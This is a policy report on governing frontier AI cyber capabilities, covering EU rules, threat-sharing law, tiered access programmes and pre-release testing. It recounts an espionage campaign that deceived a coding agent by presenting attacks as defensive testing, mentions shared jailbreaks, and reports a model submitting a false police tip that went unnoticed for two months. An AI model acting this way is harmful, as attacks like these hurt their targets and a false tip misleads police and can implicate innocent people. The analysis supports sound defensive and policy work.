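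The law presumes that a model has capabilities that create systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold or learning that it will. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, using evidence such as test results, model size and number of users. This power will become more important as developers achieve the same results with less training compute.

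The developer of such a model must test it, reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft. Developers can show compliance by following a code of practice, which lists help with cyberattacks among the risks they should assess. A regulator can therefore ask about a model's ability to find software flaws without waiting for an attack on a particular sector. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model itself and fine the developer up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers do not need its approval before releasing a model.

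These duties generally apply only once a developer places the model on the EU market. An American company that tests an unreleased model in California may have no duties to the Commission yet, even if the model escapes and attacks a computer in Europe. Several of the incidents behind the FTC inquiry involved unreleased models. Developers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. A fine is a weak deterrent for a foreign developer with few assets or sales in Europe.

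### Whether existing law is enough

Sector regulators know which mistakes matter in their field. A missed tumour and a false alarm have different consequences, and a medical regulator can weigh them against each other better than a general AI agency could. Rules on how AI is used also last longer than compute thresholds. A bank has to explain why it refused a loan, whether its model took 10^22 or 10^26 operations to train.

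Frazier's article in The Regulatory Review adds an argument about the cost of regulating "boring AI", such as productivity tools, tutoring programs and health-care scheduling. Consumer protection and anti-discrimination law already cover the harm these tools may do. A large company can pay lawyers to work through additional AI rules, but a small one often can't, and some of the most useful applications, such as tools for people with rare diseases, may come from small organisations. This is a good reason not to require every clinic that automates its appointments to meet the same duties as a frontier developer.

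The case for leaving frontier developers to sector regulators is weaker. If 200 hospitals and banks rent the same model, each may have to test it, and one update can make all 200 sets of tests out of date. None of them can inspect the weights, and none is responsible for the model's effects on the others. The developer could run many of the common tests once and share the results, though each hospital or bank would still need to check its own use.

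Frazier also wants new legislation for dangerous new capabilities rather than reliance on existing law. He wants Congress to require both security tests for systems that can act on their own and supervised access to biological design tools. A model that finds software flaws at a scale no human team could match would also justify such rules.

Koonin argues against regulating development on the grounds that a government cannot verify what other countries are building, and that countries will abandon limits that put them at a disadvantage. This is a serious objection to any plan to stop a capability from appearing anywhere in the world, but a weaker one to a duty to report accidents. If an American developer's AI agent breaks into a hospital's network, officials can require a prompt report regardless of what developers in China are doing. Some American states have begun to write such duties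 into law.

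## Intelligence sharing between companies and governments

Mandatory reports to officials cover past attacks and accidents. Companies and governments also share information voluntarily to try to prevent future ones. This sharing does not restrict anyone's chips, weights or access, so it helps only if a recipient acts on a warning.

Information moves through four routes. In the United States, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 (the 2015 Act) protects much of the information shared through the first two.

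| Route | What people share | Main protection | Main obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company to company | jailbreaks, attackers' methods, suspicious accounts | private agreements, the 2015 Act | competition law, trade secrets |
| Company to government | attacks, software flaws, worrying test results | the 2015 Act | liability, fear of enforcement |
| Government to company | attackers' identities and tools | rules on handling secret material | secrecy, shortage of staff |
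| Testing institute to testing institute | test methods and results | agreements between governments and with developers | trade secrets, classified tests |

### Who knew about the 2025 espionage campaign

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected suspicious use of its coding agent. It attributed the activity with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which had built software to direct the agent and falsely presented its tasks to the agent as defensive security testing. Woodward and Rogoyski recount that the group targeted about 30 organisations in technology, finance, chemicals and government, and broke into a small number of them. The agent did an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. It explored networks, exploited flaws, collected passwords and sorted stolen data, while human operators stepped in at a few decision points.

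Anthropic described its response in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, published on 13 November 2025. Over the ten days after detecting the campaign, it banned accounts as it identified them, notified affected organisations where it thought appropriate, and coordinated with the authorities.

| When | Who | What they could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Before mid-September | the targets | signs of an intrusion in their own networks |
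| Mid-September | Anthropic | the accounts, the instructions and the pattern across targets |
| The next ten days | affected organisations and the authorities | what Anthropic told them |
| 13 November | the public | the group's general method |

Each target could see at most its own part of the campaign, while Anthropic could tell that one group was behind all of it because the work ran through Anthropic's servers. If the group had used an open-weight model on private machines, no AI company would have had anything to report.

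Everyone else waited about eight weeks for the announcement. Some delay is reasonable, since an early announcement could have tipped off the operators while Anthropic was still tracing their accounts. But the method was easy to copy. Woodward and Rogoyski note that the group's tools were unsophisticated and largely open source, and that the novelty was in how it organised them and in the volume of work. Another group could have used the same method in October against companies that did not know about it.

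### Warnings between AI companies

When one provider bans a group, the group can move to another provider's model. Suppose three providers each have an independent 30 per cent chance of noticing a campaign that uses all of their models. If the first to notice tells the other two, each provider's chance of finding out about the campaign rises from 30 per cent to about 66 per cent (1 − 0.7³).

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, runs a channel for such warnings. Its six members (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) signed a voluntary agreement in March 2025. Experts and lawyers had spent the previous year working out what it should cover, according to the forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*.

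The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists three kinds of information that members may share:

- weaknesses in models, such as jailbreaks or poisoned training data
- threats, such as attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model, and who may be behind them
- dangerous capabilities, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks.

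Members may use what they receive only for nine listed purposes, all related to safety and security. For example, a company can use a rival's report to create training data that closes a known safety gap, but it cannot use the report to improve its model's programming ability.

A narrow list of permitted subjects makes it easier to show that the exchange is about security. This matters under competition law because rivals who exchange commercial information could use it to coordinate prices or release dates. The limits also protect trade secrets, since a working jailbreak can reveal a lot about how a company's safeguards operate.

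The Frontier Model Forum's February 2026 update, *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, reports that members had exchanged security flaws, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The Forum had also used this material to develop test data for requests that could be either innocent or dangerous. It credits the channel with concrete improvements but does not say how many warnings members had sent, how quickly they sent them or whether any had stopped an attack. The exchanges are confidential, so outsiders cannot tell what members learned about the espionage campaign before November 2025.

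The channel also leaves out companies that are not members. The American advisory of September 2026 accused DeepSeek of distilling Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok, but Grok's developer is not one of the six. The Forum plans to open the agreement to other frontier companies first.

In June 2026, its director, Chris Meserole, asked Congress for clearer guidance on what companies may share under competition and export control law, especially about distillation (Meserole 2026, *Testimony of Chris Meserole*). Export law matters because a rival's security team may include foreign citizens, to whom the deemed-export rule applies. The exemption for reporting software flaws to the people who fix them may not cover a warning about how someone is extracting a model's reasoning.

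### What the 2015 Act protects

Before 2015, company lawyers often advised against sharing information about cyberattacks. Lawfare notes that worries about liability and competition law discouraged sharing even where the actual risk may have been small.

The Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026) explains that the Act lets companies share information about cyber threats with one another and with the federal government without antitrust liability. The Act also protects them from lawsuits over sharing and exempts the shared information from public-records laws. Companies must remove personally identifiable information before sharing. WilmerHale's *Critical National Security Law, CISA 2015, Set to Expire* (2025) adds that sharing does not waive legal privilege, and that the government may make only limited use of the information for regulatory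 enforcement.

The Act fits some of what an AI provider learns from an attack, such as the internet addresses an attacker used or the flaw they exploited. It applies less obviously to a jailbreak that gets a model to explain how to grow a pathogen. A lawyer could argue that the jailbreak defeats a security control, but nobody has attacked a computer network in the usual sense. The Act does not specifically mention AI. Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that share threat information, thinks the existing definitions could cover much of what AI companies need, but he supports adding definitions for things like distillation attacks (Roll Call, *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*, 2026).

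Lawyers also disagree about whether the liability shield protects organisations that act on a warning. WilmerHale reads the shield as covering monitoring but not the operation of defensive measures. *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, includes deploying defensive measures among the protected activities. The difference could matter to a hospital whose machines stop working after it installs a fix that another organisation shared.

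Companies also worry about what officials will do with the information. Amazon reportedly demonstrated the jailbreak that led to the June 2026 order against Fable 5. It is not publicly known whether that finding reached the government under the 2015 Act, or whether the Act's limits on regulatory use would apply to an export licence requirement. A company that finds a weakness in a partner's model may still hesitate to tell officials if doing so could lead to a worldwide shutdown.

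### A law on short renewals

Congress limited the Act to ten years, and it expired on 30 September 2025. Congress revived it on 12 November, the day before Anthropic published its account of the espionage campaign, so the Act's protections were missing for most of the time between detection and disclosure. There is no evidence that the lapse delayed Anthropic, which had already begun notifying people in September.

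The first renewal ran only until 30 January 2026 (Congressional Research Service). On 3 February, President Trump signed a second, which applied retroactively from the original expiry date and lasted until 30 September (Mondaq, *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September*). A retroactive renewal protects a company that shared information during the gap, but the company could not have relied on that protection at the time. A third short renewal moved the expiry date to 11 December 2026 (DiMolfetta 2026, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*).

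Banks, utilities and other industries want Congress to extend the cyber threat-sharing law through 2035 (DiMolfetta, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*, 2026). A long extension has support in both parties, but Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible for it, will not accept one without an amendment to stop officials from pressing social media companies to restrict speech. A draft AI bill from June would also extend the law through fiscal 2035, but it ties the extension to a much more contentious three-year override of state laws on AI development (GovTech, *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years*, 2026).

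The Congressional Research Service warned that information exchange could collapse if the Act expired, but the effects so far look milder. Daniel told Roll Call that he had not seen "too much change", though uncertainty may have discouraged new organisations from sharing. The Act had been working poorly even before it first expired. *CISA 2015 Reauthorization*, a 2025 alert from Wiley, reported that sharing with the Department of Homeland Security had fallen to an all-time low because of continuing fear of liability, the narrow range of information covered, too much low-value data, and how little the government sent back.

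### What governments tell companies

The 2015 Act requires federal agencies to have procedures for sharing threat information with companies, in both classified and unclassified form. Much of the unclassified sharing is automatic. An agency loads an indicator, such as the address of a malicious website, onto a server, and the server sends it to participants' security equipment. An agency can share an address it discovered through a secret operation without revealing the operation.

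Intelligence sharing works less well for AI misuse than for network attacks. A firewall can block an address within seconds, but somebody has to study a new way of deceiving a model before they can train a classifier to recognise it. They may also need to know who is using the technique and why, and those details are more likely than an address to reveal a secret source.

The reported suspicion that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos may be an example. If officials did suspect this and, as Anthropic says, never raised it with the company, they withheld a warning from the people best placed to find and close the group's accounts.

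Shortages of money and staff add to the problem. Daniel said that companies were receiving fewer alerts from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the federal agency that helps companies and civilian departments defend their networks. The National Institute of Standards and Technology now adds context to only some of the software flaws it records. CISA is also absent from the White House's AI task force. Geller (2026) reports in *As the White House touts its AI task force* that experts worry the group could have trouble working with power companies and other infrastructure operators without CISA.

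### Exchange between testing institutes

Government testers can compare what they know about a model's capabilities. Britain and the United States signed a memorandum of understanding on AI testing in 2024, and their institutes assessed Kimi K3 together in July 2026. Institutes can compare such results only if they share their tasks, the software around the model and the number of tokens they allowed. If two institutes use the same test, their agreement is weaker evidence because any mistakes in the test would affect both results.

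Kimi K3 was a relatively easy case because Moonshot was about to publish the weights. A developer that shows an unreleased model to one government may not want another government to see the results, because they could leak or a foreign regulator could use them against it. An institute that shares results without permission could lose access to the developer's next model.

National security is another barrier to sharing intelligence. In an executive order of 2 June 2026, President Trump directed officials to create a classified process for measuring models' cyber capabilities and deciding which models count as "covered frontier models". Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* contrasts this with the EU AI Act, whose criteria are public. Secrecy makes it harder for a developer or an attacker to prepare for the test, but it also prevents a European institute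 from checking an American result unless the United States lets it see how the test works.

### The AI cybersecurity clearinghouse

The June order also created a body to handle the many software flaws that AI was finding. The Treasury secretary had 30 days to form it with help from the National Security Agency, CISA and the national cyber director, according to *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues. The body was to coordinate the search for flaws, confirm that they were real, and help get the most important fixes to users. Participation is voluntary.

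The White House (2026) launched the clearinghouse on 14 July under the name Gold Eagle. If a bank uses an AI model to find a flaw in a widely used open-source program, and two other companies find the same flaw, all three can report it to Gold Eagle, which checks and merges the reports. The program's maintainer then receives one confirmed report instead of three uncertain ones. It arrives through VINCE, an existing disclosure platform that the government operates with Carnegie Mellon University. Gold Eagle also tries to direct searchers towards different programs so that they do not all examine the same code.

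SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) notes that Gold Eagle mainly coordinates and does not direct companies to repair flaws. At launch, the administration did not name the participating companies, although Anthropic had said it would take part. It also did not explain how it would protect a list of unfixed flaws, which would be extremely valuable to an attacker. Two weeks later, K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026) found no published guidance on how to join, what confidentiality rules applied or how officials would set priorities.

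The White House said at launch that Gold Eagle had begun to receive and prioritise flaws, but it gave no numbers. By early September, CISA had published guidance and the Wiley alert had described the process in some detail, but the alert did not report how many flaws Gold Eagle had confirmed or how many fixes had followed. The public evidence therefore shows that the clearinghouse exists and accepts reports, but not that it has sped up repairs. Experts interviewed in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) thought the government's promises were overblown, though they saw some value in helping organisations decide what to fix first.

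Cybersecurity Dive reports that two programmes similar to Gold Eagle already existed. The Linux Foundation had created Akrites with support from Anthropic and Microsoft, and the security firm Chainguard had launched Athena with partners including Cisco and JPMorgan Chase. If the three programmes do not exchange reports, a maintainer could receive separate reports of the same flaw from each. Two days after the June order, Meserole advised Congress to strengthen existing channels before creating new ones. But a federal clearinghouse may be able to combine companies' findings with secret government information, which a private programme generally cannot do.

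### When nobody notices in time

In July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam. Anthropic later included the incident in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026). The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (October 2026).

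The police had the tip from the start but could not have known that an AI model had written it. Anthropic had access to the model's activity but had not noticed what the model had done, so a sharing agreement between them would not have helped until it did. If the tip had been more convincing, detectives might have spent those two months investigating an innocent person.

Better monitoring would shorten this kind of delay more than a new reporting channel would. A duty to report promptly could still help by giving the developer a reason to look for problems, provided that the deadline can start before the developer finds one.

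### Finding flaws faster than anyone can fix them

Even when companies share information promptly, it can arrive faster than people can use it. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Infosecurity Magazine, November 2026) reports a count of Anthropic's public ledger by the security firm VulnCheck. VulnCheck found 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to maintainers, so about 4 per cent had a fix.

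Anthropic's own count for early November was higher, at 629 known patches out of almost the same total, so the two counts probably use different definitions of "fixed". A patch can exist before anyone records it in the ledger, and for months before users install it.

On either count, reports have come in much faster than fixes. If Anthropic's 629 patches arrived evenly over the seven months from April, maintainers produced about 90 a month. At that pace, fixing the remaining 4,458 flaws would take more than four years, even if nobody found another. It may take less time, because maintainers had received some reports only recently and AI can help write fixes, but AI will also keep finding flaws.

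Many of the maintainers are volunteers. Sending them more reports can make matters worse if they lose time to false alarms and duplicates, or if a serious flaw gets lost among minor ones. Nick Andersen, CISA's acting director, called for "ruthless prioritization" in August. Sorting and merging reports is therefore probably the most useful thing Gold Eagle can do with its current powers. Someone still has to write, test and install each fix. The Frontier Model Forum likewise says that having a system to receive reports of incidents involving AI models doesn't make an institution able to respond to them.

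### Where a warning is enough

Sharing intelligence can be enough on its own when the recipient of a warning has both the power and a reason to act on it. An AI company can close an account that a rival has identified, a bank can block a malicious address, and a target can change its stolen passwords. Sharing suited the espionage campaign because the targets wanted the intruders out and could remove them without anyone's permission.

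Intelligence sharing can support action that takes money, labour or legal authority, but it cannot replace them. After a warning, a volunteer may still need to be paid to repair a program, and an official still needs the legal power to withdraw a dangerous model. Voluntary sharing is also a poor way to learn about a company's own failures, since the company can leave out whatever might embarrass it. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could require some organisations, such as cloud providers, to share threat information. The Forum warns that companies will say less in a voluntary exchange if taking part exposes them to reporting duties. Lawmakers could address both concerns by requiring reports of serious incidents while protecting early warnings about smaller ones.

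Even a good warning between providers soon stops being useful if the group it describes can easily change names. Anthropic could give a rival the details of every account the espionage group had used, but the group could sign up with the rival the next day under a different email address.

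## Identity checks, trusted partners and guarantees of access

A provider that knows who its customers are can ban a person or an organisation instead of an email address. It can also offer graded access, where what a user can do with a model depends on who they are and what they need it for.

Cybersecurity calls for a separate access route for defenders because they send the same requests as attackers. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) explains that the company's public models block most cyber work to limit what attackers can do. Without a separate route, Anthropic would have to refuse both groups or help both.

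### From the identity check to the appeal

According to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, an individual shows a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation also gives its legal name, address and registration number. These checks link an account to a person at the time of verification, but they don't show who uses the account later. An API key, for example, is a string of characters that works for anyone who copies it. Anthropic therefore makes API keys in its lowest tier of special access expire within seven days, and will stop accepting API keys in that tier on 15 December 2026.

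The provider then sets tiers. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has had three since October 2026.

| Tier | Work it allows | Who can apply | Users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | responding to attacks, studying malware, confirming flaws | organisations and individuals | no default limit | two days |
| Red Team Access | authorised test attacks, writing exploits | organisations | up to 75 | two weeks |
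| Specialized Access | authorised test attacks on systems such as power grids | organisations | up to 25 | none |

Moving up a tier relaxes the safeguards but does not remove them. Anthropic prohibits extortion, mass destruction of data and physical damage in every tier. A security firm also needs separate approval to work for clients, who usually receive finished reports and do not use the model themselves. Without these limits, one approved firm could sell the capability to anyone.

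OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* worked similarly in June 2026. Most approved defenders used GPT-5.5 with fewer refusals, and a smaller group could apply for GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI built for test attacks. A paid contract did not guarantee access to GPT-5.5-Cyber.

Logs help a provider notice an approved user who lied. A thief's single request to exploit a flaw looks much like a tester's, but a month of requests aimed at other people's systems looks different from a tester's work. Anthropic requires participants to let it retain their data, though organisations that already have an exemption for Fable or Mythos models can keep that exemption for internal work. The exemption protects confidential material but leaves Anthropic with less data to examine if something goes wrong.

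Both companies can withdraw access easily. Anthropic may do so "at any time in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that violates its policies. OpenAI can suspend a customer without a refund. Its customers, except some government bodies, must also cover what OpenAI owes third parties if someone misuses their credentials, which gives them a strong reason to watch their own staff.

Appeals are the least developed part. Anthropic lets rejected applicants reapply after seven days and offers an appeal form to people whose accounts it has banned, but it reviews its own decisions. Even an accurate check needs a good way to correct mistakes. If 10,000 people apply, ten of them attackers, and the checks stop nine of the attackers but also refuse 5 per cent of the honest applicants, about 500 honest people are refused. They make up roughly 98 per cent of all refusals, and one attacker still gets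 in.

A security researcher described such a case on OpenAI's forum, in *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*. OpenAI kept refusing the researcher's individual application even though the identity check had succeeded, while Anthropic had accepted the researcher instantly. OpenAI's support staff reportedly could not escalate the case. One anonymous post cannot show how common this is.

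### How banks check their customers

Banks have done similar work for decades, mainly to prevent money laundering. An American bank verifies a customer's identity and, if the customer is a company, generally also the identity of anyone who owns at least a quarter of it. The bank has to understand what the account is for and look for transactions that don't fit. It reports suspicious ones to the Treasury, usually within 30 days, and is not allowed to tell the customer.

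The AI programmes copy banks' questions about identity and purpose, and some of their monitoring. But the law makes banks check every customer, while AI companies wrote their own rules and mostly check people who ask for more access or whose accounts look suspicious. A company's name, address and registration number don't reveal who owns it. Under the November 2026 chip rule, chip exporters and data centres are expected to investigate ownership. American AI companies have no general duty to report a suspicious customer, although Anthropic agreed to report malicious activity when Commerce withdrew its order.

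A bank can sometimes freeze stolen money before it leaves, but an AI provider cannot recall an answer. An attacker can also divide a job into harmless-looking questions for several AI companies, just as money launderers divide cash into deposits small enough to avoid an automatic report.

Heavy penalties in banking can also hurt honest customers. Some banks have closed the accounts of charities working in war zones and of small money-transfer firms because checking them cost more than they brought in. An AI company facing large fines for serving a bad customer might likewise find it cheaper to turn away every small foreign hospital than to check each one.

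### The first trusted partners

On 26 June 2026 the American government and OpenAI each gave a first group of users access to a restricted model. A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 without a licence to a list of organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff. According to Semafor's *Exclusive / US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026), the list covered more than 100 American institutions, including large companies and government agencies.

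The basis for choosing the organisations was unclear. In a statement quoted by Mayer Brown, Anthropic described them as American organisations that "operate and defend critical infrastructure". *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model* (Fatimah, 2026) reported that it was unclear which companies would be selected. Lutnick could change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

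One clue to the government's thinking is Semafor's report that officials had worried one of Anthropic's earlier partners was too closely linked to China. The partner was reportedly a South Korean telecommunications company. Such links may be a sound reason to exclude a company, but a company that doesn't know the reason cannot dispute it or fix the problem.

OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models the same day to about 20 companies. *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (Axios, 2026) reports that the government had approved each company. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) describes a looser process in which OpenAI shared names and officials gave feedback. *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (OpenAI, 2026) says only that the company was limiting the release at the government's request and had told the government about the partners'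 participation.

OpenAI opened the models to everyone on 9 July. The day before, in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), a White House official denied that the company had needed clearance: "No such permission is required or granted". Both accounts can be true if officials had no legal power to refuse a customer and OpenAI chose to follow their advice anyway, as it had good reason to do two weeks after the order against Anthropic.

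OpenAI objected to making this process permanent because it keeps the best tools from cyber defenders and foreign partners, among others. Roytburg and Nolan also report that critics fear discrimination. If a bank gets a strong model two weeks before its competitor, it can find flaws in its own systems first and perhaps build products sooner. A government that picks the banks without published criteria or an appeal can reward its friends, and a bank it leaves out will suspect favoritism even if the choice was honest.

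The companies' own programmes are more open about their criteria. For Red Team Access, Anthropic lists the evidence it accepts, including particular professional certificates. OpenAI's criteria are vaguer and include an applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem", which could favour large firms. Anthropic reviews every application for Specialized Access together with American government officials.

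### One hospital and three kinds of check

In a hypothetical case, a hospital in Utrecht has a security team of four Dutch analysts and one American. They have found a possible flaw in the network that controls the hospital's drug pumps and want an AI model's help to confirm it. The model's provider could check their nationality, their employer or their purpose. The table compares them with two other people.

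| Person | Admit Americans only | Admit staff of listed organisations | Admit people defending their own systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch analyst at the hospital | no | no | yes |
| American analyst at the hospital | yes | no | yes |
| Dutch engineer at a listed American company | no | yes | depends on the job |
| American criminal | yes | no | no, unless a lie succeeds |

The nationality check admits one of two colleagues who do the same job and excludes the other, and it also admits the criminal. The order of 12 June was stricter because it also covered exports to any destination, which would have shut out the American in Utrecht. Christakis makes the same criticism of the order in *The Anthropic episode*, saying that it excluded allied defenders and did not address American criminals.

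Checking a user's employer is quick and makes somebody responsible for the user. But staff at a hospital in Utrecht can't pass the check until an official in Washington adds the hospital to the list of approved employers, while a Dutch engineer whose employer is listed passes even if the engineer's work has nothing to do with security.

The purpose check leads to the most sensible decisions but is the hardest to carry out, because the provider must decide whether to believe the applicant. The hospital could apply for Defense Access, which covers confirming flaws. It would have to verify its business, describe its work and state that it has certain protections, such as a second login step. If all went well, the team would have an answer in about two days.

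If the team also wants to try to break into the pump network, it needs Red Team Access. The hospital would have to name its testing team, show that someone with authority over the systems approves each test, and prove that it has a security programme, for example with a recognised certificate. It would also have to provide its listing in a sector registry and either proof that team members have offensive security qualifications, public evidence of the team's work or a redacted test report. Five generalists might not have these. Anthropic advises organisations that rely on outside testers to have the testing firm apply, so the hospital might have to pay a firm for a report.

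These requirements are reasonable for a tool that can break into hospital computer systems. But a large American bank could meet them with paperwork it already has, while a small hospital with older machines might need months.

### Why allies fear withdrawal

After the June order, French politicians from nearly every party called for independence from American AI. Jean-Luc Mélenchon, on the left, spoke of "a digital colony of the U.S.", and Jordan Bardella, on the far right, urged support for the French developer Mistral. Woodward and Rogoyski report that President Macron warned that European governments could not build on models that might disappear overnight.

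Christakis thinks Europeans misread the order as an attack on them. According to press reports, officials first asked Anthropic to withdraw the models for everyone, Americans included. Export control was the strongest power they could use immediately, and it happens to apply to foreigners. For the first two weeks, the effect was the same everywhere. Whatever the motive for the shutdown, the government restored access along national lines on 26 June, when American institutions got Mythos 5 back while officials abroad did not know when they would.

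Woodward and Rogoyski expect governments to bargain with this kind of selective access. An ally might have to limit its technology dealings with China, as the United Arab Emirates did for its AI partnership with the United States. Allies already get access at different times. Axios' *OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product* (2026) reports that in April OpenAI began briefing Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, America's closest intelligence partners, so that they could apply for access to GPT-5.4-Cyber. The News International's *EU cybersecurity agency granted access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 model for testing* (2026) reports that the agency had access by September, three months after the model's release.

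### GPS and Galileo

Europe has faced a similar choice over satellite navigation. The American military runs the Global Positioning System (GPS), which had graded access. Until May 2000, the United States deliberately added errors to the public signal, which could put a civilian receiver off by about 100 metres, while American forces and approved allies used an accurate, encrypted signal.

President Clinton ended the errors added to the public GPS signal, but the United States kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis. European governments approved the development of their own system, Galileo, in 2002. In 2007 the United States announced that its next generation of satellites would be unable to add errors to the public signal. This was a stronger promise than a change of policy, because a later president could not quickly reverse it. Europe still continued with Galileo, which began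 its first services in 2016.

Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that the mere possibility of denial drove allies and rivals to build alternatives, at a combined cost of tens of billions of dollars. Fear of denial was probably not the only reason, since European governments also wanted work for their space industries, and receivers that use both systems are more accurate.

An AI provider can withdraw access more precisely than the operator of GPS can. A navigation satellite broadcasts to everyone below it, so cutting off one country tends to affect its neighbours and any Americans there. An AI provider can close one hospital's account without affecting any other hospital. Carrying out a threat to withdraw access therefore does less harm to others, though the provider loses a paying customer.

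Copying the Galileo solution would also be harder. A satellite navigation system remains useful for decades, whereas a frontier model can fall behind within months. Woodward and Rogoyski expect single training runs for large frontier models to cost more than a billion dollars by 2027. They estimate that a country could instead spend tens to low hundreds of millions to run open-weight or licensed models for its government and vital services. Those models would not match frontier models, but they would keep essential work going if a foreign provider closed the country's accounts.

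### What would make a guarantee believable

Woodward and Rogoyski want allied governments to negotiate standing assurances that include published criteria for restrictions, advance consultation, remedies and exemptions for allies. Each of these would have addressed a complaint from June. Lutnick's letter of 26 June offered Utrecht none of them, and its list could change without warning, even for the organisations on it.

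Both the company and its government would have to guarantee access, because the company cannot promise to ignore its government's orders, and the government cannot easily promise that the company will stay in business or keep its prices down. A president's assurance may not last beyond that president's term, so a treaty or statute would be worth more.

The length of notice matters because open-weight models take time to catch up with the best public models. In December 2026 the best open-weight model was about three months behind on general tests and about five months behind on cyber tasks. With 90 days' notice, an ally losing access to a new model could often move its general work to an open-weight model of similar ability by the time the account closed, but its security team might have to use a weaker model for two months.

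No government would promise 90 days if attackers were using a model to shut down a power grid, but it could promise to treat defenders differently. Woodward and Rogoyski propose schemes that preserve access for allied cybersecurity agencies, operators of vital services and the teams that respond to cyberattacks, even when others lose it. Officials could suspend public access within hours while the hospital in Utrecht kept its access. The provider would have to check the hospital beforehand, since Anthropic could not sort its users in the 90 minutes it had in June.

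The remedy for a broken promise of access has to penalize the side that breaks it. Compensation might do that, but it could not restore a hospital's records after an attack. A stronger guarantee would be to keep a copy of the model's weights on a secure server in the ally's country, so that the model would continue to run after a dispute began. But thieves would then have another place to steal the weights from, and the United States could no longer withdraw the model if it turned out to be dangerous, so Washington would probably offer this guarantee to very few allies, if any.

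Until someone offers a credible guarantee of access, Woodward and Rogoyski advise using at least two independent suppliers, keeping an open-weight model on local machines and regularly practising the switch. They point out that a presidential memorandum of June 2026 also tells US national-security agencies to use diverse suppliers.

### Privacy, small defenders and open-weight models

Graded access requires people to give up information. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s new privacy policy collects biometric data from flagged Claude users* reports that from 8 July 2026 Anthropic could collect templates of users' facial geometry. Unlike a password, a person's face cannot be replaced if the data is stolen. A company spokesperson said the collection applied to a small group whose accounts it had flagged for possible violations, and gave them a way to appeal instead of losing access. Persona, an outside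 verification company, holds the ID images and selfies, and Anthropic says it does not train models on them.

The logs are also sensitive. If the hospital's team spends a month asking a model about weaknesses in its pumps, the logs are a guide to attacking the hospital. Anthropic plans to let eligible organisations store this data in cloud systems they control, which would reduce the risk of one large leak, provided they protect it at least as well as Anthropic would.

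Another objection is that the defenders who most need help are the least able to qualify for it. Woodward and Rogoyski warn that organisations with old systems and little money face stronger attackers but cannot use AI defences. Anthropic partly addresses this by opening its lowest tier to individuals on ordinary paid plans. On 8 October 2026 Anthropic (2026) also began offering free security scans to open-source projects, and sending engineers and models to the defenders of industrial systems. A volunteer on an open-source project can receive a list of flaws and proposed fixes without having to qualify for access. The programme for vital services starts with power, water, transport and government systems, so the hospital may have to wait.

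Someone who fails the checks, or resents them, can turn to an open-weight model once one is good enough. Slow checks may drive honest customers to do the same. If a hospital switches after waiting weeks for approval, the provider can no longer monitor how it uses AI, and no attacker has been stopped.

Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips for running Kimi K3, so the hospital would probably have to rent the hardware, and the hosting company could ask for identification too.

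## Testing before release and the power to block it

A government can have experts test a model for dangerous abilities before release. If they find one, the developer may have to add safeguards, restrict the model to approved users or withhold it. Such a scheme needs a good test and someone with the legal power to act on the result. The American scheme of June 2026 provided for a test but gave nobody that power.

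### From a list of dangers to a decision

Someone first has to choose which abilities count as dangerous. Anthropic's June 2026 proposal covers four: biological weapons, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, loss of control over AI systems, and AI that speeds up AI development (Quartz, 2026).

Testers then try hard to get the model to do the dangerous task. They switch off its safeguards, give it good tools and plenty of tokens, let it try many times, and sometimes train it further on similar tasks. A determined attacker might do all of this, so a tester who only asked a few questions would learn little.

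Officials then compare the result with a threshold. If they had restricted any model that could complete cyber tasks of eight hours or more, the leading models AISI tested would have fallen below the threshold with AISI's smaller token budget and above it with the larger one. The threshold must therefore specify the token budget and tools used in the test.

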